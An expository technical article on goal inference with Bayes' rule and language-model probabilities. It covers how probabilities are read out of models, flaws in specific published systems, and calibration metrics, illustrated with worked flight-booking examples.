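# Calibration and Bayesian coherence of language-model probabilities in goal inference

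## Inferring a person's goals with Bayes' rule and a language model

Goal inference is the task of working out what a person wants from what they say and do. The evidence is usually limited, since a short request or a single choice between two products can fit several different aims, and an assistant must either act on one of them or ask. *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models* (Li, Tamkin and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of someone who enjoys reading tennis articles, who may follow the professional circuit or want to improve their own serve. An assistant that assumes one of these goals will recommend the wrong articles to some users. If it instead assigns a probability to each goal, it can consider both and update the probabilities as the user clicks on more articles.

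Cognitive scientists and roboticists have long inferred people's goals with Bayes' rule, a theorem about how evidence should change probabilities. In the last few years, researchers have started to take some of the numbers the rule needs from large language models, the text-predicting systems behind chatbots, because these models can assign a number to almost any goal a person can describe. Those numbers may not behave like probabilities. This matters because an assistant that is wrongly sure of a person's goal will act on it when it should ask what the person wants.

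### Bayes' rule over goals

The method starts from a list of goal hypotheses, each a candidate description of what the person wants. For a goal hypothesis $g$ and a piece of evidence $e$ (a sentence, a click, a purchase), Bayes' rule is

$$P(g \mid e) = \frac{P(e \mid g)\,P(g)}{\sum_{g'} P(e \mid g')\,P(g')}$$

The *prior* $P(g)$ is the probability of goal $g$ before observing the evidence $e$. The *likelihood* $P(e \mid g)$ is the probability of $e$ if $g$ were the true goal, and the *posterior* $P(g \mid e)$ is the probability of $g$ after observing $e$. The denominator adds up the prior times the likelihood for every goal on the list, so that the posteriors sum to 1.

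The term "likelihood" causes confusion because "likely" and "probable" are synonyms in everyday English. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayes' Theorem* calls the terminology unfortunate but by now unavoidable. A likelihood is the probability of the evidence given a goal, not the probability of the goal, and likelihoods need not sum to 1 across goals. If people with either of two goals would say the same sentence with probability 0.9, hearing it doesn't help determine which of the two goals a person has.

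With two possible goals, it is easier to work in odds because the denominator cancels. The posterior odds then equal the prior odds times the likelihood ratio, as Arbital's *Bayes' rule* states.

$$\frac{P(g_1 \mid e)}{P(g_2 \mid e)} = \frac{P(g_1)}{P(g_2)} \times \frac{P(e \mid g_1)}{P(e \mid g_2)}$$

A traveller might want either to save money or to save time. If the traveller wants to save money, the probability of picking the cheaper, slower of two flights is 0.75 in this example. If the traveller wants to save time, it is 0.25. The likelihood ratio is 0.75/0.25 = 3, so an assistant that starts at even odds should move to 3:1 in favour of "save money" after seeing one such choice, a probability of 0.75. Four such choices give odds of 3⁴, or 81:1, a probability of about 0.988. Choosing the fast flight divides the odds by 3, so three cheap bookings and one fast one give odds of 9:1.

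The result also depends on the prior. If only one traveller in ten cares mainly about money, the odds start at 1:9, one cheap booking brings them to 1:3, and it takes four to reach 9:1. The multiplication also assumes that the choices are independent once the goal is fixed. Four bookings that all follow one employer's travel policy are closer to one piece of evidence than to four, so 81:1 would badly overstate the evidence.

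### How people choose

The figures 0.75 and 0.25 have to come from somewhere. In most work on goal inference they come from a model in which people choose better options more often, though not always. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, use it as a common language for many kinds of human feedback. With a fixed set of options $C$, and with $r_g(c)$ for how good option $c$ is for a person whose goal is $g$, the probability of choosing $c$ is

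$$P(c \mid g, C) = \frac{\exp(\beta\, r_g(c))}{\sum_{c' \in C} \exp(\beta\, r_g(c'))}$$

Computer scientists call this softmax choice or Boltzmann rationality, and economists call it the multinomial logit. With only two options it becomes the Bradley–Terry model, as *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) points out. When the rationality parameter $\beta$ is zero, the person chooses uniformly at random, and when it is large, the person almost always picks the best option.

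With two options, only the difference in their value matters. Suppose the cheap flight is better by $d$ for the money-saver and worse by the same $d$ for the time-saver. The likelihood ratio of a cheap booking is then $e^{\beta d}$, where $\beta$ is the rationality parameter. The running example corresponds to $\beta d = \ln 3$, or about 1.1. Doubling $\beta$ squares the ratio to 9, so four bookings yield odds of 6,561:1 instead of 81:1. Halving the original $\beta$ yields only 9:1. Because $\beta$ sets how fast the posterior moves, an error in it compounds with every choice.

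The inference also depends on which options the person is assumed to have had. Jeon and colleagues treat switching off a robot as a choice made over doing nothing, and they warn that the robot may get the alternatives wrong when they are implicit. In the flight example, adding a second cheap, slow flight exactly as good as the first makes the formula give each cheap flight a probability of 3/7 for the money-saver and 1/5 for the time-saver. The likelihood ratio of booking one of them drops from 3 to about 2.1, although the traveller has done nothing different.

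Softmax choice is a standard but incomplete model of human behaviour. Ma, Qu and colleagues (2024), in *Goal Inference from Open-Ended Dialog*, object that people can be biased, short-sighted or unaware of what they want. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) argues for considering alternatives, such as models in which people maximize a randomly perturbed utility. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) still builds on softmax choice, using it to model people who are finding out what they like.

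*The Neuro-Symbolic Inverse Planning Engine (NIPE)* (Ying, Collins and colleagues, 2023) describes a system that uses a language model only to translate a verbal description of an obstacle course into computer code. The rest is ordinary Bayesian inference, in which a planning program scores how well each step serves each goal and softmax choice turns the scores into likelihoods. The system was tested on 18 short scenarios in which a player heads for one of three trophies. In one, the silver trophy lies three steps south and the bronze five, and the player walks four steps south. People conclude that the player wants bronze, because a player who wanted silver would have stopped at it. NIPE agreed, but OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 favoured silver when they had to rate the goals directly. Over all scenarios, NIPE's posteriors correlated with human ratings at 0.927, against 0.658 for GPT-4's direct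 ratings. These GPT models are old, and the correlations measure agreement with people rather than accuracy about the player's goal.

### Why a fixed list of goals is too narrow

In NIPE, the candidate goals were three trophies. A short list is reasonable when the situation supplies one, and engineers still build systems that way. *Intent-Informed Model Predictive Control for Shared Autonomy in Remote Manipulation Tasks* (2026) describes a remote-controlled robot that applies Bayes' rule to a finite set of candidate goals, using the operator's hand movements and gaze as evidence. Conversation does not supply such a list. *Flexible Agent Alignment with Goal Inference from Open-Ended Dialog* (Ma, Qu and colleagues, 2025) describes a shopper who begins with "buy cake ingredients", narrows this to a vanilla cake for twelve, adds "no dairy" after a question, and later names brands. A designer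 could not have listed these goals beforehand, and the shopper formed some of them only when asked.

Leaving a goal off the list of candidates amounts to giving it a prior of zero, so under Bayes' rule its posterior stays at zero whatever the evidence. As evidence accumulates, probability shifts toward whichever listed goal fits it best, even if that goal fits poorly.

One remedy is to generate hypotheses as the person acts and filter them with Bayes' rule. *Infinite Ends from Finite Samples* (Zhi-Xuan, Kang and colleagues, 2024) studied a game in which observers guess the word that someone is spelling by stacking lettered blocks. Each scene allowed between 145 and 807 English words. After every move, the paper's program used a small statistical model of letter sequences, not a large language model, to propose a few completions. It then weighted each word by how sensible the moves so far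 would be for someone spelling it. When *i* goes on top of *nk*, "pink" is an obvious guess. If *t* then goes on top of *p*, "pink" loses most of its weight, because someone spelling it would not have covered the *p*. The program also divides each new weight by the probability of proposing that word, so a word gains no weight merely from being likely to be proposed. A version that tracked only two hypotheses matched human guesses more closely than exact inference over the whole dictionary did.

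### What a language model can supply

A large language model can propose goals of any kind, supply their priors, supply the likelihoods, or output the posterior directly. Systems often combine these four roles, but each has an early example that illustrates it.

GOOD, a 2024 system by Ma and colleagues, uses a language model to propose goals. It keeps a list of goals in plain English and asks the model to role-play a person with each one. The likelihood for each goal is the probability the model then gives to the user's actual words. The list also includes "Unspecified", for which the model plays a person with no stated goal. If that entry predicts the user's words best, none of the listed goals explains them well, so the system prompts the model for new ones. For example, it would do this if the listed goals were "I want cocoa" and "I want noodles" and the user said "I'd like something refreshing".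 This is a neat way to handle a missing goal, but it depends on the model's probabilities being comparable across quite different prompts.

*LaMPP* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2023) used OpenAI's GPT-3 to supply priors about rooms, objects and the order of actions. These priors did not cover human goals, but the same method can be applied to them. The system gave GPT-3 a statement, such as that a certain room contains a certain object, and compared the probabilities of "plausible" and "implausible" as the next word. A household robot searching for objects succeeded in 66.5% of cases with these priors, averaged over kinds of object, and in 52.1% with a uniform prior. The results were weaker for sequences of actions. GPT-3 strongly favoured whatever order the prompt listed the actions in, so its probabilities did not measure a belief about the world, and more than 20 rewordings of the prompt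 did not fix this.

*Inferring the Goals of Communicating Agents from Actions and Instructions* (Ying, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2023) uses a language model only to compute the likelihood of an instruction. A human and a robot cooperate in a maze to fetch one of four gems, and the human says something like "Can you pass me the blue key?" A planner works out what the pair would do for each gem. A small version of GPT-3 then scores how probable the instruction is given the important steps of that plan, and ordinary code multiplies this score by a uniform prior and by the softmax likelihoods of the moves. The posteriors correlated with human judgements at 0.96. Ying and colleagues chose the small model because they found it reasonably calibrated at scoring sentences and didn't need a larger model's fluency.

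Li, Tamkin and colleagues had GPT-4 estimate the final probability directly. In their system, GPT-4 questions a user for up to five minutes, about reading tastes for instance. It then reads the transcript and writes a number between 0.0 and 1.0 for the probability that the user would say yes to a new item. The system has no list of goals and no separate likelihood, so any weighing of evidence happens inside the model.

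Current systems still divide along these lines. In *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026) present REVOIR, a system designed to decide when an assistant should ask a question. A language model proposes what the user may intend, then rates in words how well each proposal fits the conversation. They avoided the model's raw probabilities for text because these often change with typos and length. At the other extreme, *Inverse Theory of Mind Modeling for Content Recommendation* (2026) has a model infer a web user's beliefs "without an explicit likelihood function or posterior computation". *Towards Machine Theory of Mind with Large Language Model-Augmented Inverse Planning* (2025) compares a version in which the model supplies likelihoods and a program applies Bayes' rule with one in which a single call to the model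 does everything.

MindZero, a method by Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *MindZero*, moves Bayes' rule into training. The model outputs several goal hypotheses $m_i$ with probabilities $q_i$, and receives the reward

$$\sum_i q_i \log\big[P(a \mid m_i)\,P(m_i)\big] - \sum_i q_i \log q_i$$

where $a$ stands for the actions observed so far. For any given set of hypotheses this is largest exactly when each $q_i$ is proportional to prior times likelihood, which is Bayes' rule restricted to that set. A planner or another language model supplies the likelihoods, so the trained model inherits any error in them.

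When a program multiplies the model's probabilities, the arithmetic is correct, but errors in those probabilities compound. For example, starting from even odds, a model that puts the likelihood ratio of a cheap booking at 2 instead of 3 ends with odds of 16:1 after four such bookings, instead of 81:1. When the model states the posterior itself, nothing outside the model enforces Bayes' rule. The result can also depend on whether the number is taken from the probability the model assigns to a piece of text or from a percentage it writes.

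### Calibrated, coherent, and moved by evidence

When people ask whether a model "is Bayesian", they combine three questions that have different answers. These are whether its probabilities are calibrated, whether they are coherent, and whether they change enough in response to new evidence.

A model's probabilities are calibrated if they match how often the goals turn out to be true. If the model gives "save money" a probability of 0.75 for each of a large group of travellers, about three-quarters of them should want to save money. The probabilities are coherent if they are consistent with one another, which means that the probabilities of the two goals sum to 1 and the posterior follows from the model's own prior and likelihood by Bayes' rule. Movement is how far the probability shifts from prior to posterior, compared with the shift that the evidence warrants.

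A model can do well by one measure and badly by another. Suppose a model assigns probability 0.9 to a money-saver taking the cheap flight and 0.1 to a time-saver taking it, and applies Bayes' rule correctly, starting from even odds. It is coherent, but after one cheap booking it gives the money-saving goal a probability of 0.9 when the true frequency is 0.75. A second model answers 0.5 for every traveller in a population split evenly between the goals. It is perfectly calibrated but useless, because its answer stays at 0.5 even after four cheap bookings. Rescaling can't help, since every traveller would still get the same answer. A third model correctly triples the odds of the money-saving goal after a cheap booking, but it starts from a mistaken prior of 1:9 and so arrives at a probability of 0.25.

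Good recommendations do not show that an assistant's probabilities are right. An assistant that recommends a flight for the likelier goal will offer the cheap one whether it gives that goal a probability of 0.6 or 0.988. *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs* (2026) points out that many different beliefs lead to the same choice, so a model can make the choices a Bayesian would without doing Bayesian computation. It also reports that models without special training often fail to make those choices. Qiu and colleagues measured this failure with 624 simulated flight buyers.

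## How a probability is read out of a language model

A language model works on tokens, which are words or parts of words. Given some text, it computes a score, or *logit*, for every token that could come next, and the softmax function turns these scores into probabilities that sum to 1. These are probabilities of tokens, so a further procedure, a *readout*, is needed to get the probability of a goal, such as a traveller wanting to save money. Researchers mainly use six readouts.

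| Readout | Procedure | Access needed |
|---|---|---|
| Answer token | List the goals as labelled options and take the probability of each label as the next token | Probabilities of the labels |
| Phrase probability | Multiply the probabilities of all the tokens in a phrase | Probabilities for any text one supplies |
| Fixed set | Score every answer on a list, then divide each score by the total | Probabilities of every listed answer |
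| Verbalized confidence | Ask the model to write a number | Text output |
| Sampling | Ask the same question many times and count the answers | Text output and many calls |
| Linear probe | Fit a weighted sum of the model's internal activations to known answers | Internal states and labelled examples |

Companies that sell access to a model often withhold its token probabilities. When *Implicit and Explicit Research Quality Score Probabilities from ChatGPT* (2025) appeared, ChatGPT returned at most the five most probable next tokens and Gemini returned none. Five are enough to compare two labelled options but not to score a sentence that a user wrote, because the user's next word may not be among them.

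### Single answer tokens

With two goals, the prompt might list "A: save money" and "B: save time" and ask which one the traveller wants. The readout is the probability the model assigns to "A" and to "B" as the first token of its reply. *Improving LLM First-Token Predictions in Multiple-Choice Question Answering via Output Prefilling* (2025) describes two ways this fails. The model may open with a phrase like "I believe the answer is", which leaves little probability for the labels, or it may open with "A" used as an article rather than a label.

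One way to make the outcome the likely next token is to write the start of the model's reply. In the coin-flip experiments of *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian* (2025), the user's turn asks for a toss and the reply begins "I tossed a coin and it landed on", so the next token should be the outcome. The experimenters averaged over 50 wordings of this sentence because any single wording may shift the result.

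The order and names of the options also affect the probabilities. Mondal, Dolamic and colleagues (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Exhibit Cognitive Dissonance?*, gave models from May 2024 a choice between equally likely options labelled with letters, and the models usually favoured the first. When the options were "Left" and "Right", Llama-3-70B strongly favoured "Left", and reversing the order did not produce an equally strong preference for "Right". An assistant that always lists "save money" first may therefore give that goal too high a prior. Averaging over both orders removes the effect of position but not of wording.

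### Whole phrases

Most goals and nearly all utterances are longer than one token. The probability of a phrase $u$ with tokens $u_1, \dots, u_n$ after a text $x$ is

$$P(u \mid x) = \prod_{i=1}^{n} P(u_i \mid x, u_1, \dots, u_{i-1})$$

In practice, programs add the logarithms of the token probabilities instead of multiplying the probabilities. Since no probability exceeds 1, long phrases tend to score lower than short ones. If every token has probability 0.5, a phrase of three tokens gets 0.125 and a phrase of six gets about 0.016. A common correction, which *LUMOS* (2026) uses, is to take the $n$th root of the product, where $n$ is the number of tokens. This makes answers of different lengths easier to compare, but the result is no longer the probability of the phrase.

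The length correction distorts likelihood ratios. When a program scores the same utterance under two goals, the length doesn't change, so there is no length bias to remove. Taking the root only weakens the evidence. Suppose a sentence of 12 tokens is 81 times as probable under "save money" as under "save time". After the correction, the ratio is $81^{1/12}$, or about 1.4. A procedure's *update exponent* is the power to which it effectively raises the likelihood ratio. Bayes' rule requires an exponent of 1, but the correction makes it 1/12 in this example.

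A phrase can also lose probability to its synonyms. *Surface Form Competition* (Holtzman, West and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of "computer" and "PC", which split the probability of a single concept. Suppose a model completes "The traveller wants to" with "save money" at 0.30, "spend less" at 0.20 and "save time" at 0.25. If a program scores only "save money" and "save time" and rescales them to sum to 1, the money-saving goal gets 0.30/0.55 ≈ 0.55. Counting "spend less" as the same goal raises this to 0.50/0.75 ≈ 0.67.

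Holtzman and colleagues' correction reweights each option by its probability given the task context without the particular question. This raised the accuracy of GPT-2 and GPT-3 on various multiple-choice datasets. The correction is less suitable for reading out a prior, because correcting for how common a phrase is can also remove the information that some goals are more common than others.

*Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy* (2023) shows that synonyms cannot change the top answer if the probability outside the list is smaller than the gap between the two best listed answers. In the example, the probability outside the list is 0.45 and the gap is 0.05, so synonyms could change the top answer. Even when the condition is met, it guarantees only which answer comes first, while Bayes' rule is calculated from the probabilities themselves.

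Duplicates on the goal list cause the opposite error. If a language model proposes four wordings of "save money" and one of "save time", equal priors for the five entries put the odds at 4:1 in favour of saving money before the traveller has done anything.

### The surrounding text and post-training

Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, held answers fixed and changed only the text before them. They used five open models and four question-answering datasets, and scored each answer by the geometric mean of its token probabilities. The mean score was 0.149 when the answers followed the bare question and 0.732 when they followed the prompt that had originally produced them. The ranking of the answers also changed, so rescaling the scores would not undo the effect. In 8 of the 20 combinations of model and dataset, changing the context reversed whether the token score or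 the model's written confidence was better calibrated. This may be why earlier comparisons of the two disagree.

*Post-training*, which turns a text predictor (a *base model*) into an assistant that follows instructions, also changes token probabilities. *Diversifying RLVR Rollouts via First-Token Exploration* (2026) examined the first token of solutions to school mathematics problems. The post-trained version of Gemma4-31B gave its top-ranked first token a probability of 0.995 and its twentieth about 3 in 10 million, yet forcing it to start with a lower-ranked token hardly changed how often it solved the problem. The base version spread its probability more evenly, and its success rate fell from 70% with the top-ranked token to 55% with the twentieth. In the post-trained model, a very low probability therefore indicated unusual wording rather than a worse solution.

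### Written numbers, samples and probes

Verbalized confidence avoids problems of phrase length and works with any model that produces text, but models use few of the available numbers. *Hearsay or Fact?* (2026) summarizes earlier work in which stated confidence fell mostly between 80% and 100%, and mostly on multiples of 5. *Rescaling confidence* (2026) traced the rounding to the token probabilities. On a scale from 0 to 100, multiples of 5 accounted for 92.4% of the probability on the five most likely tokens for Llama-4-Maverick and 94.1% for Qwen3-235B. A scale from 0 to 20 lowered both figures below 70%.

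Rounding does the most harm near certainty. After four cheap bookings, the correct posterior in the flight example is 0.988 (81:1). A model that writes only multiples of 5% must write either 95% (19:1) or 100%, which no later evidence can lower under Bayes' rule. Small models may not vary their answers at all. According to *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026), post-trained models with 3 to 9 billion parameters report near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time, whether or not they are right.

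Asking for several candidates, each with its own probability, reduces the error, according to the work that *Hearsay or Fact?* summarizes. Comparing alternatives also helps with token probabilities. *From Atomic Evidence to Logical Composition* (2026) tried four readouts on Llama models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. A multiple-choice question between a statement and its opposite gave more accurate final answers than judging each statement separately as true or false, sampling, or asking for a score from 0 to 10. The comparison did not measure whether the probabilities were calibrated.

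Huang, Diggans and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating LLM-Generated Preference Distributions*, asked nine open-weight models to write out a full probability distribution over 300 US airports that a described traveller might fly to. When the same model answered repeatedly, its leading destinations soon stabilised, but they differed from model to model. Llama models of different sizes agreed on the top five in fewer than 13% of cases, and changing the model moved the distribution more than changing the prompt did. An assistant's prior over destinations would therefore depend heavily on which model its developer had picked, and repeating the question to that model would not reveal this.

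A probability can also be estimated by sampling many replies and counting how often each answer appears, instead of asking the model to write a number. If a model answers "save money" in 15 of 20 independent replies, the estimate is 0.75, with a standard error of about 0.1. The count also depends on the *temperature*, a setting that controls how random the output is. For one-token answers, a temperature of $T$ raises the odds to the power $1/T$, so a temperature of 0.2 turns odds of 3:1 into 243:1. Sampling is also impractical for estimating the likelihood of a particular sentence. If the sentence has a probability of one in a million, it would take millions of replies to see it a few times.

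Probes estimate confidence from the model's activations. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?* (2026) found that a representation of confidence forms just after the answer, and that the model retrieves it later when it writes the number. This representation accounted for much of the variation in stated confidence that token probabilities did not explain. A probe's output depends on what its designer fitted it to predict. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* cites a finding by Miao and Ungar that the signals for calibration and for stated confidence are orthogonal in the model's activations, so a probe fitted to one does not measure the other. Fitting a probe for goals would require examples in which the person's true goal is known.

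### What a likelihood has to be

Most of these experiments concern a model's confidence that an answer is right. A likelihood is a different kind of number. It belongs to a distribution over everything the person might say, given the goal, so for each goal $g$

$$\sum_{u} P(u \mid g) = 1$$

The sum runs over utterances $u$ while the goal stays fixed.

A language model can supply such a distribution. If the prompt tells it to play a traveller who wants to save money, the phrase formula above gives a probability to every possible reply. These probabilities sum to 1 if each reply includes the end-of-turn marker. Post-trained models tend to produce the most typical answer, so the traveller they play probably speaks with less variety than real travellers do.

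GOOD, the 2024 system by Ma and colleagues that scores a user's words under each goal, starts from these phrase probabilities. Write $\pi(u,g)$ for the score of utterance $u$ when the model plays a person with goal $g$. The paper then defines the likelihood as

$$P(u \mid g) = \frac{\pi(u,g)}{\sum_{\hat g} \pi(u,\hat g)}$$

where the sum runs over the goals on the list. This is not a distribution over utterances. Suppose "I'd like something sweet" scores 0.020 under "I want cocoa" and 0.001 under "I want noodles", while "Something warm, please" scores 0.030 under both. The formula gives the first sentence 0.95 under cocoa and the second 0.50. These two sentences alone add up to 1.45, before counting anything else a person who wants cocoa might say.

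The mistake is harmless in a single update. The divisor, which can be written $Z(u)$, depends on the utterance but not on the goal, so the ranking of the goals survives. The posterior survives as well, because $Z(u)$ cancels when the result goes into Bayes' rule:

$$\frac{\frac{\pi(u,g)}{Z(u)}\,P(g)}{\sum_{\hat g} \frac{\pi(u,\hat g)}{Z(u)}\,P(\hat g)} = \frac{\pi(u,g)\,P(g)}{\sum_{\hat g} \pi(u,\hat g)\,P(\hat g)}$$

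What the paper calls a likelihood is really the posterior for someone who started with equal priors.

The division discards how well the goals fit in absolute terms. Scores of 0.02 and 0.01 become 2/3 and 1/3, and so do scores of two in a billion and one in a billion. GOOD's "Unspecified" entry recovers some of this information, but its prompt differs most from the others because it contains no goal. Kim and Kang's results suggest that this difference could change the score by itself, though they did not test prompts without a goal.

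A goal added mid-conversation scores too low if the system has stored each earlier goal's score already divided by the total. Suppose the first utterance scored 0.02 under cocoa and 0.01 under noodles, stored as 0.67 and 0.33. The system then adds lemonade, which also scores 0.02. The total is now 0.05, so lemonade gets 0.40 against cocoa's stored 0.67, although both goals predicted the utterance equally well. Multiplying such scores over several turns would put lemonade further behind with each turn. The system can avoid this by storing the undivided scores, scoring the whole conversation under the new goal, and dividing once at the end.

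GOOD avoids this error by rescoring every goal after it changes the list. Its published pseudocode has a different gap. The update receives the goal list, the latest question and answer, and the transcript, but no earlier posterior. The likelihood of a whole conversation is a product over its turns,

$$P(u_1, \dots, u_T \mid g) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} P(u_t \mid u_1, \dots, u_{t-1}, g)$$

The probability of the user's turns given a goal is a product with one factor per turn (leaving out the assistant's questions for brevity), and the pseudocode scores only the last factor. Putting the earlier turns in the prompt does not make up for their missing factors. If a shopper says "no dairy" in the first turn and "thanks" in the fifth, "thanks" is about equally probable under every goal, so the ranking loses the evidence from the first turn.

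It is also unclear whether GOOD sums logits or log probabilities. The paper describes summing logits but then converting "log likelihoods" to probabilities. A token's log probability is its logit minus a normalizing term that depends on the prompt, and therefore on the goal. For example, a logit of 5 with a normalizing term of 6 gives a probability of $e^{-1}$, or 0.37, while a higher logit of 6 with a term of 9 gives a lower probability of $e^{-3}$, or 0.05. Summing raw logits could therefore rank the goals wrongly.

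Ma and colleagues tested the scoring on multiple-choice questions with five answers, using four rephrasings of each answer as candidate goals, for 20 goals per question. They scored the words of the correct answer under each goal and counted a success when a rephrasing of that answer ranked first. The 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 succeeded 94.4% of the time and the 70-billion-parameter version 88.3%. The test mainly measures whether a paraphrase makes the original wording more probable, which is easier than inferring an unstated goal. It also checks only the ranking of the goals, not whether the posteriors are calibrated.

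### The 2025 successor

The new version of GOOD, the system in *Open-Universe Assistance Games* (Ma, Qu and colleagues, 2025), later retitled *Flexible Agent Alignment with Goal Inference from Open-Ended Dialog*, no longer uses token probabilities. Instead, a language model compares two candidate sets of goals and picks the one that is more likely given the dialogue. The winner gains 2 wins and the loser gains 2 losses. In a tie, both sets gain 1 win if the model rates both likely, or 1 loss if it rates both unlikely. For each set, $\alpha$ is the number of wins plus 1, and $\beta$ is the number of losses plus 1. The system models the set's true win rate with a Beta distribution, a standard distribution for an unknown proportion, whose mean is $\alpha/(\alpha+\beta)$. It acts on sets whose mean is high enough and whose variance is low enough.

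Pairwise comparison needs only text output, so it works with closed models. On 30 multiple-choice questions whose options included rephrasings of the right answer, it found the answer every time, while asking directly for the most likely goal or for a distribution succeeded in 56% to 63% of cases. When a model had to generate the candidates itself, pairwise comparison fell to 33%, about the same as the other methods. It helped the model choose among the listed goals but did not make up for a missing one.

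But a win rate is not a posterior. Suppose goal A beats B and C, and B beats C. The means are then 0.83, 0.50 and 0.17, which sum to 1.5 rather than 1, and they would be the same whether A was slightly or overwhelmingly more probable. The variance is also a misleading measure of uncertainty about the user, because it shrinks as the system makes more comparisons, even if the user has said nothing new.

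### Whether any readout is the model's belief

Mondal and colleagues gave early evidence that it is too simple to treat one of these numbers as the model's belief and the others as distorted versions of it. They compared a model's *Stated Answer*, its reply to a multiple-choice question about a probability, with its *Revealed Belief*, the probabilities it gave to different endings of a sentence such as "The die lands on face". For a single fair die, the large models almost always chose the correct multiple-choice answer, yet their sentence completions favoured face 1. But when the prompt disclosed part of the result, for instance that the face was even, the completions gave the excluded faces almost no probability, while the multiple-choice answers were often wrong.

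These models date from May 2024, and newer ones may do better. The name "Revealed Belief" is also too strong for what the method can show. A completion probability is a prediction of how a text continues, and people who write about dice may mention some faces more often than a fair die would land on them. This is an advantage when estimating a likelihood, which here is the probability of someone's words, but a drawback when estimating a prior over goals, because people may write about a goal more or less often than they have it.

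Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, propose judging a stated probability by the model's decisions. They ask whether a roughly rational agent who really held that probability could have made the same choices. The test allows the agent some randomness, as in softmax choice, and does not assume any particular values for the outcomes.

The first of two conditions the stated probability has to meet is that, once it is known, the model's decision adds no information about the truth. If a model states a 30% chance of disease for each of 100 patients, and 30 of them are ill, the stated probability is perfectly calibrated. But if the model diagnoses the disease in 20 of these patients, and 12 of those 20 are ill, the illness rate is 60% among the diagnosed and 22.5% (18 of 80) among the rest. The decisions must then reflect something about the patients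 that the stated probability leaves out.

The second condition is that the model's choices change with the probability it states. As the stated probability of disease rises, the model should shift toward actions that are worth more if the patient is ill. Both conditions are necessary, since an agent that states random numbers and acts at random would meet the first. Yamin and colleagues prove that together they are also sufficient, meaning that if both hold, some near-rational agent with the stated belief would produce the same data. The model may still not hold that belief, since a model that misreported its beliefs skilfully enough could meet both conditions.

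The four medical settings were structural heart disease, diabetes, fever in children and crying in children. The first two used real patient data, and the others used probability models built by a paediatrics expert. For 200 cases in each setting, the model stated a probability and, in a separate conversation, decided whether to diagnose the condition, rule it out or defer. The models tested were DeepSeek R1, Llama 4 Scout and GPT-5 at two levels of reasoning.

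All 16 combinations of model and setting failed the first condition. To measure how much information was missing from the stated probability, Yamin and colleagues predicted each patient's true condition from it, with and without the model's decision. Adding the decision reduced the squared error by an average of about 15% for Llama and 5% to 6% for the others, though for some combinations it did not reduce the error. The second condition was clearly violated only by Llama in the fever setting, and choices rose clearly with the stated probability in nine combinations.

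The readout may have lost some of the missing information. Rounding to multiples of 5, or random variation between replies, would hide some of what the model had computed about a patient even if its decisions followed a single underlying probability. The method would also work with token probabilities or probes, but Yamin and colleagues applied it only to numbers the model wrote. They are wary of probes because the labels used to fit them bring in outside information, which makes it hard to call the output the model's own belief.

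The same test would also work for an assistant that infers goals. Among travellers to whom it gives a 60% chance of wanting to save money, those it offers the cheap flight should be no more likely to want to save money than the rest. Qiu and colleagues make a related comparison between stated preferences and recommendations in their flight task. If an assistant failed the test, recalibrating its stated probabilities would not help, because people with the same probability before recalibration would still share one afterwards. When Yamin and colleagues recalibrated the medical models' probabilities, the decisions still carried information beyond those probabilities.

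## Whether probabilities over goals match how often the goals occur

Calibration, the match between stated probabilities and actual frequencies, has an exact definition. Let $C$ be the probability the assistant gives to "save money" for a traveller, and let $Z$ be 1 if that traveller wants to save money and 0 otherwise. Perfect calibration means that

$$\Pr(Z = 1 \mid C) = C$$

for every probability the assistant gives. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) uses this definition for a model's confidence in its own answers, with $Z$ recording whether the answer is correct. Most studies of language models measure calibration in that sense. Goal inference needs more, because Bayes' rule uses the probability of every goal on the list and not only the favourite's.

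### Three scores for twenty travellers

Suppose an assistant gives ten travellers a probability of 0.9 of wanting to save money, and nine of them do. It gives ten others 0.3, and five of them do. *Expected calibration error* (ECE) sorts the predictions into bins by stated probability and averages the gap between the mean stated probability $\bar p_b$ and the observed frequency $\bar y_b$, weighting each bin $b$ by its share of the $n$ predictions:

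$$\text{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{n}\,|\bar p_b - \bar y_b|$$

The gap is 0 for the first ten travellers and 0.2 for the others, so the ECE is 0.10. The *Brier score* and the *logarithmic score* instead compare each probability $p_i$ with the outcome $y_i$, which is 1 or 0:

$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i (p_i - y_i)^2 \qquad \text{Log} = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_i \big[y_i \ln p_i + (1-y_i)\ln(1-p_i)\big]$$

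Lower is better for all three. The table adds two other assistants that serve the same twenty travellers.

| Probability of "save money" | ECE | Brier | Log |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 for the first ten, 0.3 for the others | 0.10 | 0.190 | 0.553 |
| 0.7 for everyone | 0 | 0.210 | 0.611 |
| 0.9 for the first ten, 0.5 for the others | 0 | 0.170 | 0.509 |

Fourteen of the twenty travellers want to save money, so the assistant that always says 70% has an ECE of 0. It still has the worst Brier and logarithmic scores because it does not distinguish between travellers. If everyone in a bin gets the same probability, the Brier score is the sum of a calibration part, the average of $(\bar p_b - \bar y_b)^2$, and a remainder, the average of $\bar y_b(1-\bar y_b)$. For the first assistant, the calibration part is 0.02 and the remainder is 0.17. Recalibration removes the 0.02, but only better information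 about individual travellers can reduce the 0.17.

A low ECE is therefore weak evidence by itself. *Confidence Comes from Experience* (2026) does not highlight the best ECE in some of its results because methods that flatten every score towards one value get almost zero. ECE also depends on the choice of bins. If an assistant gives a goal a probability of 0.82 for each of ten people, nine of whom have it, and 0.88 for each of ten others, eight of whom have it, the first probability is 0.08 too low and the second is 0.08 too high. These errors cancel in bins 0.1 wide, which put all twenty people together, so the ECE is 0, but bins 0.05 wide separate the two groups and give an ECE of 0.08.

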